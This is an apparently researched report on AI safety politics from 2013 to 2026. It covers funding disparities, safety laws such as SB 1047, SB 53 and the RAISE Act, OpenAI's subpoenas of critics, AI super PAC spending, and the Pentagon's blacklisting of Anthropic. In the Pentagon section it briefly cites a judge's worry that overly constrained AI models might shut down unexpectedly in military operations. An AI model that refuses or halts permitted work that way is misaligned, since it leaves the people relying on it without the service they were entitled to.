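| 2013–2015 | MIRI takes in $1.7 million in 2013; Musk gives $10 million for research in 2015 | A few dozen | Google buys DeepMind for $600 million |
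| 2017 | Open Philanthropy grants $30 million to OpenAI, then still a nonprofit | – | DeepMind loses about £300 million in a year |
| 2022 | FTX's Future Fund commits about $160 million to all its causes, then collapses | About 400 | OpenAI trains GPT-4 for more than $100 million |
| 2023 | Britain gives a new AI taskforce £100 million; OpenAI promises a safety team a fifth of its computing power | – | Microsoft reportedly invests $10 billion in OpenAI |
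| 2024–2025 | Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives more than $205 million | About 1,100 | OpenAI and its partners announce $500 billion of data centres over four years |
| 2026 | Anthropic's founders promise to give away 80% of their wealth, to causes of their choice | – | Anthropic raises $30 billion in one funding round |

The figure for Coefficient Giving comes from Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient. Training one frontier model in 2025 took hundreds of millions of dollars of computing, so two years of grants from the field's largest donor might not have paid for it. Coefficient gave a little over $100 million a year, while the data-centre plan works out at $125 billion a year, more than a thousand times as much. The plan was only an announcement, but even a tenth of it would have far exceeded the grants.

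Demand for training places in AI safety grew faster than the number of jobs. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to the field with experienced researchers, received about twenty times as many applications in 2025 as in 2022, and became almost as hard to enter as Harvard. ChatGPT was released during that period, so, as with the polls, it is hard to tell how many applicants came because of the warnings and how many because AI had become the most exciting subject in computing.

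The labs' promises of support were less reliable than grants. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its team working on controlling superintelligence 20% of the computing power the company had secured. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and the company dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

Government institutes gained access that donors could not buy. Britain's taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and tested unreleased models with the labs' agreement. The American institute began with only $10 million and could not require labs to hand over models. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded a safety nonprofit, became its head of safety.

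### Donors, labs and Washington

Less than three weeks before ChatGPT appeared, the collapse of Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX showed the safety field how much it depended on a few rich people. The staff of his Future Fund resigned on 10 November 2022 because they doubted that it could honour its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Open Philanthropy paused most of its new commitments in the area while it worked out what it could afford. The bankruptcy estate later asked grant recipients for money back and demanded records from the Center for AI Safety, which had received $6.5 million. Publicity and warnings about AI played no part in this harm, and a better-known field with more donors would have been less exposed to it.

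As the field grew, most independent groups still relied on donors connected with effective altruism because American science agencies had little interest in alignment research, Transformer reports. Its example is METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and it had hired people from organisations connected to its funders. These ties help testers understand the models and get access to them, but they also give outsiders reason to wonder how harshly METR would judge its staff's former employers.

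Money can also influence which questions researchers study. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in explaining how neural networks work internally "misguided" and blamed it on the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and allied grantmakers. Donations from Anthropic's staff, who have pledged shares worth billions, could make the field less dependent on Coefficient but more dependent on Anthropic's share price. Researchers who want Anthropic to slow down might then lose funding if it did.

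In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers across Washington, mostly through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that placed fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw politicians' attention from present harms such as bias to speculative disasters. They also feared licensing rules that only the largest companies, including some with ties to the same donors, could afford.

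Open Philanthropy and Horizon replied that the funder did not choose the fellows or direct their work, and that the fellows took instructions from the offices they served. This answers the charge that a donor was secretly giving orders, but not the subtler complaint that a programme can affect policy just by selecting people who already share certain worries. That December, Politico reported that companies including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had also helped fund fellowships for congressional staff working on AI.

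Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) made a similar case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a paper for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies the social effects of automated decisions. They wrote that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that its fellowship had placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. Loi and colleagues call this a direct channel of influence. But the placement came before ChatGPT and the Senate's forums existed, so the funder cannot have chosen Heinrich for that role. It is also unclear what, if anything, Katz persuaded him to do.

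Their wider objection is that an official who multiplies a tiny chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live will always put existential risk ahead of present injustice. This is a fair criticism of some philosophical arguments for working on AI safety. It applies less to the extinction statement, because people who expect superintelligence within their own lifetimes can fear it without counting future generations.

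A quieter field probably would not have avoided the story. Horizon's fellows were already in Washington when hardly anyone outside the field was paying attention. They became newsworthy because AI policy suddenly mattered, mostly as a result of ChatGPT. Discretion then made an ordinary kind of lobbying look like a plot.

### From Bletchley to Paris

For a few months the safety field got much of what it had asked governments for. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies training very large models to report the training to the government and share their safety test results. The threshold was 10^26 operations, more computing than developers were known to have used for any model at the time. Politico reported that RAND, a think tank led by Jason Matheny, had helped write these requirements after receiving more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy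 that year.

Two days later Sunak opened his summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. The commitments were weak, since neither document required anyone to stop development. But rival powers had now endorsed an argument that its proponents had struggled to get heard at machine-learning conferences a few years earlier.

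Most of the American part ended after the presidency changed hands. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed another that made American dominance in AI the goal of policy. The same week, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, apparently at a much lower cost.

The next summit, held in Paris that February, was called the AI Action Summit. Vice-President JD Vance told attendees that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". About sixty countries signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes went on testing models, so their work changed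 less than the language used to describe it.

### Who wanted a race with China

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI its first recommendation. A government had heard that superintelligence was possible and wanted to get it first, as those who had argued for keeping quiet had dreaded. Critics noted that the commission offered little evidence that China had such a programme. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, advised the head of Palantir, a company that sells AI software to the US military.

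In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. He was close to the safety field, having worked for the FTX Future Fund and then on OpenAI's superintelligence team. He predicted AGI by about 2027, argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and expected the government to take over the work through something like the Manhattan Project. He took loss of control seriously, but saw it as a reason to hurry because he thought a comfortable American lead would leave time to solve the problem.

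People on the EA Forum argued about their share of the blame. One contributor thought it predictable that some people, after years of hearing that superintelligence was near and immensely powerful, would ignore the danger and try to build it first. Another replied that much of the field had kept quiet about how powerful AI could become, and that this had probably not helped, because the power becomes obvious as it arrives. The second contributor also asked what the alternative was, short of lying.

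States were already competing over AI before ChatGPT, which supports the reply. China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Vladimir Putin said the same year that whoever led in AI would rule the world. An American commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, urged the country in 2021 to win the competition, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The officials involved were thinking about weapons, surveillance and economic power, which gave them reason to want an advantage even without a theory of superintelligence.

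The safety field had some ties to that policy, though. Open Philanthropy had paid $55 million to start CSET, whose researchers studied how to limit China's access to chips. CSET's founder, Matheny, was working in the White House during 2021 and 2022. Some people in the field supported the controls because they thought a larger American lead would leave more room for caution. In the racing model of 2013, a larger lead does make the leader more careful, but only if the rivals don't respond by becoming more hostile.

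Opponents of the pause letter raised the China argument almost at once. Schmidt said in April 2023 that he opposed a six-month pause because it would simply benefit China. He already believed in the competition with China and cited it in response to the warning. Vance did much the same in Paris. Neither man's desire to beat China appears to have come from warnings that AI might kill everyone.

The evidence suggests that people who wanted a race anyway borrowed half of the risk argument. They kept the claim that advanced AI would give enormous power to whoever had it and dropped the claim that nobody might be able to control it. The commission probably chose AGI as its goal, instead of better drones or chips, partly because of the people who had written about AGI for twenty years. But by late 2024 Altman was saying the same thing to investors and heads of state, with a product to show them,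 so the idea would have reached Congress even if the safety field had stayed silent.

Some people who had warned of extinction tried to stop the proposal. In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in a paper that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke China to sabotage it. Schmidt had moved some way from his 2023 position. Congress did not create the programme the commission wanted. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission to speed up science with AI, and in his order he compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The mission was meant to produce discoveries in fields such as energy and medicine, and it included no commitment to build AGI.

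### A warning about succeeding too soon

In the late spring of 2023, a contributor to the EA Forum worried that the campaign might have succeeded too well too early. The contributor thought that AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, perhaps twenty or thirty, but the public was hearing that the danger was close. If nothing terrible had happened by 2028, the contributor argued, the alarm would look silly, politicians who had risked their reputations would be embarrassed, and it would be harder to convince anyone when the real danger came. The contributor advised being frank about the uncertainty, not celebrating, and staying on good terms with researchers who studied the present harms of AI, since they might end up looking right.

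Readers who replied disagreed about what a slow decade would feel like. One expected AI to keep doing impressive things, so nobody would think the warnings foolish. Another thought people would enjoy the benefits, see no disaster and conclude that the "doomers" had cried wolf.

Part of the warning came true much sooner than 2028. Within two years, concern about extinction had fallen in American polls, Washington had abandoned Biden's order, and a vice-president was mocking safety in front of other governments. The quarrel with researchers on present harms also continued, as the AlgorithmWatch paper shows. The contributor had feared that disappointment with AI would be the cause. Instead, AI improved quickly, and many politicians decided that it was too valuable to slow down.

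The later part of the forecast has held up poorly. By the time of the public alarm in September 2026, AI had advanced so far that the 2023 letters looked early but hardly ridiculous. The first reply was right about this, and the second describes 2024 and early 2025 fairly well.

If the signatories had waited until the danger was clearer, there would probably have been no declaration signed by China in 2023, and Britain might not have had an institute testing models by the time they became dangerous. The letters did give the leaders of the backlash in Washington a word to run against, but the backlash would most likely have come anyway, since it followed an election and the arrival of a Chinese competitor.

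## Companies against safety laws and the groups behind them

Warnings about extinction did AI companies little harm. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models, and two weeks later he signed the extinction statement. By August 2024 OpenAI was opposing a California bill that would have required less than he had proposed. Companies became more hostile as binding laws became more likely, although one famous attack on the AI safety field came before any such law was close to passing.

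### A manifesto and a failed firing

On 16 October 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He listed existential risk, sustainability and tech ethics among the names for what he called a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology. He wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths a form of murder. His firm invests in AI companies, so he had money at stake, but he was mainly answering people whose warnings had become famous.

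A month later, on 17 November, four members of OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. One of the four was Helen Toner of CSET, who had recently co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's conduct on safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman had tried to get her off the board. Microsoft offered jobs to anyone who left, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Toner and two of the other three lost their seats.

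The investor Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, blamed Altman's firing on the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, but the evidence for this is thin. MLex (2025) reports a court order about a memo on Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The board had reviewed the memo before the firing, which suggests a dispute over executives' behavior. A law firm that reviewed the firing in 2024 concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not led to it, though OpenAI commissioned the review and published only a summary.

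The firing still had lasting consequences for the safety field. According to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, investors reportedly balked at leaving a nonprofit board in control after it abruptly removed the chief executive. OpenAI planned a restructuring to reassure investors. Several small charities campaigned against the plan, and in 2025 OpenAI's lawyers targeted those charities.

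### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, and Encode, a small AI policy group that a 15-year-old had founded in 2020.

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to do so.

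OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator opposed the bill. So did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, and several prominent AI researchers, including Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

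Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener in August that the bill could drive engineers and businesses out of California and that Congress should set the rules. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so moving the head office would achieve nothing. He also pointed out that Congress had not acted.

The objection about open models was harder to answer. Meta let anyone download and modify its models, and both its critics and its supporters could see that a developer has little control over what strangers do with a copy. Wiener amended the bill so that anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model became responsible for the result. The original developer could still be liable for cheaper changes. Researchers who released models freely had reason to worry about this even if they had no financial stake in the industry.

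Other claims were misleading. Some venture capitalists warned that founders could go to prison under the bill, which originally made it perjury to lie to the state in a safety certification. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called the warning a misrepresentation, but Wiener removed the perjury provision anyway.

The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, so it might burden large models doing harmless work and miss small, specialised ones that were dangerous. This was a reasonable criticism of the threshold, but a law without it would have covered many more companies, which the firms lobbying for a veto were not asking for.

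### Two weaker laws and preemption

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which left out the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and the general duty to prevent severe harm. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. The law requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, issue a report when they release a new model, tell the state about critical incidents and share their assessments of catastrophic risk (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*).

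New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after lawmakers agreed to drop the ban and cut the fines by 90%.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
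| What happened | Newsom vetoed it, September 2024 | Newsom signed it, September 2025 | Hochul signed it, December 2025 |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat | $1 million | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

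Under SB 1047, the largest fine for a first offence with a $100 million model would have been about $10 million. SB 53's main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

Even so, while legislators were negotiating SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Newsom's office asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Kwon later insisted that OpenAI "did not oppose" SB 53 and had only offered comments on harmonising it with other standards. He added that OpenAI had signed the European code and was testing its models with the federal institute. The proposed exemption would therefore have covered OpenAI itself, so the request seems little different from opposition.

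The industry's larger goal was preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters argue that a company can't sensibly follow fifty sets of rules for one model. Critics answer that Congress has no law of its own to replace the state ones. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute in New York, noted that the ban's backers had already signalled plans for another attempt.

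In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The advocacy group Demand Progress says in Radio Free's *New website tracks AI dark money campaign spending* (2026) that by June 2026 he and congressional leaders were again pushing for a ban on such laws. A ban would also have overridden state laws on fake videos, hiring software and much else, so the companies would have had reason to want one even if nobody had raised the risk of human extinction.

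### OpenAI subpoenas its critics

Starting in August 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) lists Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, and The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee. These groups had criticised OpenAI's restructuring, and some had also worked on AI laws.

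A sheriff's deputy delivered OpenAI's demands to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Encode had only three full-time staff. The blogger thezvi reprinted the demands in *OpenAI #15*. Six of the nine concerned Musk's attempt to buy OpenAI or ties to Musk, in some cases along with ties to Meta or the Future of Life Institute. In the other three, which were not limited to these subjects, OpenAI asked for the name of every funder with the date and size of each gift, every document about OpenAI's governance, and everything "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". SB 53 was still before the legislature when Calvin received the demands.

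OpenAI asked Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, for all his funding sources and all his documents on the company's governance, although his group had filed nothing in Musk's case. Johnston had organised an open letter about OpenAI's restructuring and helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, a report that drew on confidential conversations with former employees. He said he would happily have told the company that he wasn't funded by Musk. The group's tax return, which OpenAI could have checked, showed that it had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year.

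Neither group gave OpenAI everything it asked for, but refusing took work. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the demands required extensive searches and that fighting them would cost as much as complying. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, but every insurer turned him down, and at least one explicitly cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Landymore, in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, attributes the refusals to news coverage of the subpoena. In 2026 the subpoenas were still one reason charity leaders felt uneasy about OpenAI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has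 other nonprofits on edge*.

Kwon defended the subpoenas in public. He argued that Musk was suing to damage a competitor and that Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments without fully disclosing who funded it. OpenAI wanted to know whether rivals were behind its critics. Kwon described broad wording, such as a demand for "all" documents, as a normal opening position that lawyers on both sides then narrow. OpenAI has also alleged on its website that Musk and his intermediaries ran a smear campaign against it, and that Musk coordinated with Mark Zuckerberg.

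Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later collaborated with some of the groups, accepted that OpenAI, having accused Musk of harassing it, was entitled to relevant evidence from third parties if its requests were narrow and well founded. He thought these requests were neither. Encode's brief included information about its funding, and three of the other groups had filed no brief, but all the groups had campaigned against the restructuring.

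Some of OpenAI's suspicions were flimsy. It suspected that the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity was connected to Musk because the coalition's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, the elderly couple who owned the house explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street.

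The main court ruling went against OpenAI, but it did not settle whether the nonprofits had to comply. Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that on 29 August 2025 a federal magistrate judge blocked further demands for evidence about Musk's bid and Meta's part in it until later in the case. The judge had reconsidered an earlier decision "having seen the scope" of what OpenAI sought. Calvin says OpenAI never replied to Encode's formal objection, and by October Kwon was saying that the period for gathering evidence had closed.

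Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that the subpoenas did not seem great, and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He thought OpenAI should fight Musk and take part in debates about laws such as SB 53, but must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

It is unclear whether OpenAI's leaders meant to intimidate anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee, who said he had covered such cases for twenty years without seeing a company behave like this, thought it plausible that aggressive lawyers had gone too far without close supervision. But Kwon defended the requests, including the one about SB 53, which makes that explanation less convincing. Calvin kept quiet until Newsom had signed the bill so that the story would not distract from it. When he spoke out, OpenAI staff and other researchers took his side. Publicity helped Encode, but it seems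 to have made The Midas Project harder to insure.

### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million pledged. It is a network of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million. The network wanted light federal rules that would override state laws.

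It copied a method from the cryptocurrency industry. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) describes how a super PAC called Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish candidates who wanted to regulate crypto and to reward its allies. Punishing a few candidates can influence many other politicians, because anyone thinking of supporting a bill can see that they could be targeted too.

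Leading the Future's most prominent target was Alex Bores, a New York assembly member and co-author of the RAISE Act, who entered the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan in October 2025. An early advertisement against him warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Early in the campaign, the network had spent $1.95 million attacking him, while groups supporting him had spent about $600,000. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that a poll by one of those groups still put him narrowly ahead, but a poll from a candidate's supporters deserves caution.

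Public First, a rival network founded a few months after Leading the Future to support stronger safeguards, backed Bores. By the end, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge's analysis of federal filings puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum of Stan's figures. The $21.3 million was 42% of everything the networks spent in that year's primaries.

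Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future had defeated a candidate who had written a safety law, but the winner did not oppose such laws.

The attacks also brought in money for the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Axios that he began donating after he saw what Leading the Future was doing. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) found that donors mainly feared that industry spending would silence candidates. Some of the new money came from researchers at the AI companies.

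Those researchers also pressured their employers. In late September 2026, Brockman withdrew a second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested. Leading the Future reported no new donations that quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). A spokesman for Ron Conway, another major donor, said Conway regretted giving. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

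### The November results

Leading the Future spent on three competitive general-election races and lost all of them. The most expensive was in South Carolina, where it reportedly spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham for the Senate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent most of its other autumn money in safe seats, where victories are weak evidence of its influence.

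The safety side did better, but unevenly. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that the Democrats Public First backed won, while most of the Republicans it backed lost. Wiener was among the winners, taking the San Francisco seat of Pelosi, who had opposed his first bill.

Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry. Gage credits them with eleven defeats out of eleven, but that counts Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten candidates who lost were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won Congress. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who lost to a democratic socialist, and his is the only defeat that the national swing can't explain.

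Voters were also angry about data centres, a more concrete concern than loss of control. They voted against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits this anger with helping Democrats in key races. A candidate who promised to stand up to AI companies could win these voters without mentioning extinction.

### Who spent more

Gage's totals are $44.4 million for safety and populist groups and $27.9 million for industry groups. The figures come from a tracker run by Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes a program that collects federal filings every six hours. Anybody can check those filings, so the funding doesn't make the arithmetic suspect.

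Other counts cover different things:

| Source | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Curi, 14 October | Safety groups and individual donors | $48 million |
| Hashim and Irwin, 16 October | Leading the Future and its affiliates | $28.4 million |
| Sledge, 29 October | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | $50.7 million |
| Stan, 5 November | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | $79 million |
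| Gage, 6 November | Super PACs on both sides | $72.3 million |

The industry's $27.9 million is probably too low. Hashim and Irwin had already counted $28.4 million three weeks earlier, and a running total can't fall. Gage also notes that filings showed only $3.2 million for Graham when press reports put the figure at $4.8 million. But even if the whole gap between $72.3 million and $79 million were missing industry money, the industry's total would rise only to $34.6 million, still almost $10 million behind.

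A bigger problem is that the total combines safety groups with populist ones. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance want to limit the industry's power, and many of their supporters care more about jobs and billionaires than about losing control of AI. By mid-October, Guardrails had raised $11.7 million, including money for its nonprofit arm, and Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million in spending. Subtracting all of that leaves $28.7 million, roughly what the industry spent. So the industry's opponents outspent it, but groups concerned mainly with AI safety may not have.

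None of these counts is complete. Nonprofits can pay for advertisements about issues without reporting them as super PACs do. One such group, backed by White House adviser David Sacks, planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Leading the Future says it raised more than $140 million, about $90 million more than its reported spending and remaining cash combined. The $140 million presumably includes pledged money that never arrived and costs missing from the spending totals.

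### The industry's case for scrutiny

The companies can fairly complain that their opponents are no longer a few underfunded idealists. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million to its super PACs. Anthropic competes with OpenAI to sell AI, and a law requiring precautions that Anthropic already takes would cost its rivals more than it would cost Anthropic.

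Anthropic barred Public First from spending its gift on elections, but money given for education can free up other money for campaigns. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on the EA Forum, pointed out that Public First had not disclosed who funded its super PACs' first $3.48 million.

OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary made the same argument about the nonprofits. She wanted to know whether their backers held "direct equity stakes in competitors". Futurism reports that OpenAI also suspected Dustin Moskovitz, an investor in Anthropic whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants. People who read a safety group's advice on regulation ought to know that the safety field's largest donor and a frontier lab share a backer.

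Andreessen had made a more general version of this argument in June 2023. He compared campaigners for AI regulation to the Baptists who wanted alcohol banned out of conviction, and the companies that would benefit from regulation to the bootleggers who profited from the ban. In this comparison, campaigners can be sincere and still serve somebody's commercial interests.

OpenAI's president helped fund Leading the Future, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped found the group. The apparent contest between safety and industry was partly one between the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, who each financed the politics that suited them. Journalists reading public filings have raised most of the questions about Anthropic's money, and none of them required sending a deputy to a critic's house with a subpoena. Page thought that nobody has a general legal right to learn who funds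 their critics. A law requiring political nonprofits to disclose large donors would serve the public better than a subpoena, because it would also apply to Leading the Future's allies.

### Publicity or binding law

Andreessen's manifesto is the best evidence that warnings alone provoked hostility. The later and more expensive opposition followed legislation and money. Leading the Future targeted Bores because of the law he had written, and in the general election it spent the most against a candidate who attacked data centres.

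The subpoenas follow the same pattern. MIRI, whose leaders wrote a bestseller about extinction, is not among the seven groups known to have received one. The San Francisco Foundation, a local charity not known for warnings about AI, received one because it had asked the attorney general to protect the OpenAI nonprofit's assets. The Future of Life Institute's subpoena could be explained by its public warnings, since it had organised the pause letter, or by its ties to Musk, who had once given it $10 million.

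The crypto industry spent $170 million on the 2026 midterms, even though no movement had warned that crypto would kill everyone. That was more than twice as much as both sides of the AI fight spent combined, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Andreessen Horowitz helped finance that effort too. Rich companies that fear a regulator seem to spend heavily on elections whatever their critics say.

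Public alarm contributed indirectly to the companies' opposition by helping to make the bills possible. Politicians such as Wiener and Bores could hardly have won votes for a law against dangers nobody had heard of. But if the field had kept its warnings private and still sought laws, it would have faced the same lobbyists with fewer voters behind it. Encode could have avoided its subpoena by staying out of both SB 53 and OpenAI's restructuring.

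## Jacob Coxon's resignation and Washington's response in 2026

A government can hurt a research field in ways that a company cannot, such as by banning a firm's products, making its executives testify and attacking its ideas from official accounts. The Trump administration did all three between October 2025 and October 2026, and its main target was Anthropic. The administration's motives are hard to judge because Anthropic both warns about advanced AI and sells it.

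### Sacks and regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about how much AI frightened him. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, answered on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was accusing Anthropic of scaring legislators into passing laws that would favor it and hurt start-ups.

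Anthropic had backed SB 53, so he was right that the company wanted state rules. But the law's main duties apply only to very large companies, so most start-ups don't have to meet them.

This is one of the few cases in which a specific warning provoked a specific official, but he only complained. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million that July, two years after Amodei signed the extinction statement, so the warnings had evidently not deterred the military.

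### The Pentagon and two forbidden uses

The military and Anthropic fell out over how the Pentagon could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to add "any lawful use" wording to its AI contracts.

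Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a later court opinion. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

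Hegseth made the designation under two different laws. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and Trump banned the company's products across the government. Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts, with opposite results:

| Measure | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exclusion from Pentagon systems under a 2018 procurement law | A federal appeals court in Washington upheld it, 2–1, on 25 September |
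| Designation under another law | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck it down in August |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Lin blocked it |
| Trump's government-wide ban | Lin blocked it |

The judges were deciding, in effect, whether the administration had acted against Anthropic because of its opinions or because of what it refused to sell. Lin found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She saw no meaningful threat to national security, Kelley reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). The appeals court majority in Washington rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised a sobering prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down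 unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

That reasoning is reasonable for the Pentagon's own systems, since an army can refuse software that comes with conditions. It doesn't explain the wider measures well, because a contractor using Claude to write its payroll software wouldn't cause a military operation to fail. Hegseth and Trump had also publicly accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. The wider measures therefore look at least partly like punishment for the company's views.

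But the dispute began over a contract. Hegseth would presumably have given the same deadline to a company that refused the same two uses but had never mentioned extinction. Anthropic could have avoided the dispute by dropping its restrictions or by not selling to the military, and keeping quiet about AI risk would not have changed its restrictions or its sales.

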